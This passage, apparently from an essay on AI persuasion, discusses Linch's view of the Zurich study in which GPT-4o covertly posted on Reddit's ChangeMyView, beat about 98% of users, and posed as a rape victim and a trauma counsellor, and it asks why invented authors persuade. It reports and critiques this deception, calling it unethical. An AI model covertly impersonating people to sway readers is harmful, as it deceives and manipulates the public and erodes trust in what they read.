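Linch offers a different reply, arguing that experimenters hold their models back. Researchers in Zurich did not hold GPT-4o back in a covert experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where it posted without anyone being told that it was an AI. Its accounts did better than about 98% of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where paid raters judged arguments written for the same forum, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic for that reason, since people who use AI to do harm won't follow research ethics either.

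Even so, Linch's overall judgement is close to Tadepalli's. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including skills such as building relationships and capturing attention, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional because its visible effects on the world are so modest. The Reddit experiment doesn't show that AI can overcome the limit on attention either, because the forum's users had asked for arguments and were waiting to read them.

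Unlike less deceptive experiments, the Zurich study raises the question of why an invented author might persuade readers. A trauma counsellor's opinion may persuade because readers defer to expertise or feel sympathy, which would be a shared bias, or because they reasonably treat a counsellor's experience as evidence. GPT-4o's arguments might also have done just as well under an anonymous name. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash. Testing whether the invented author mattered would take an experiment in which volunteers read the same arguments with and without one, and learn afterwards that the author was invented.
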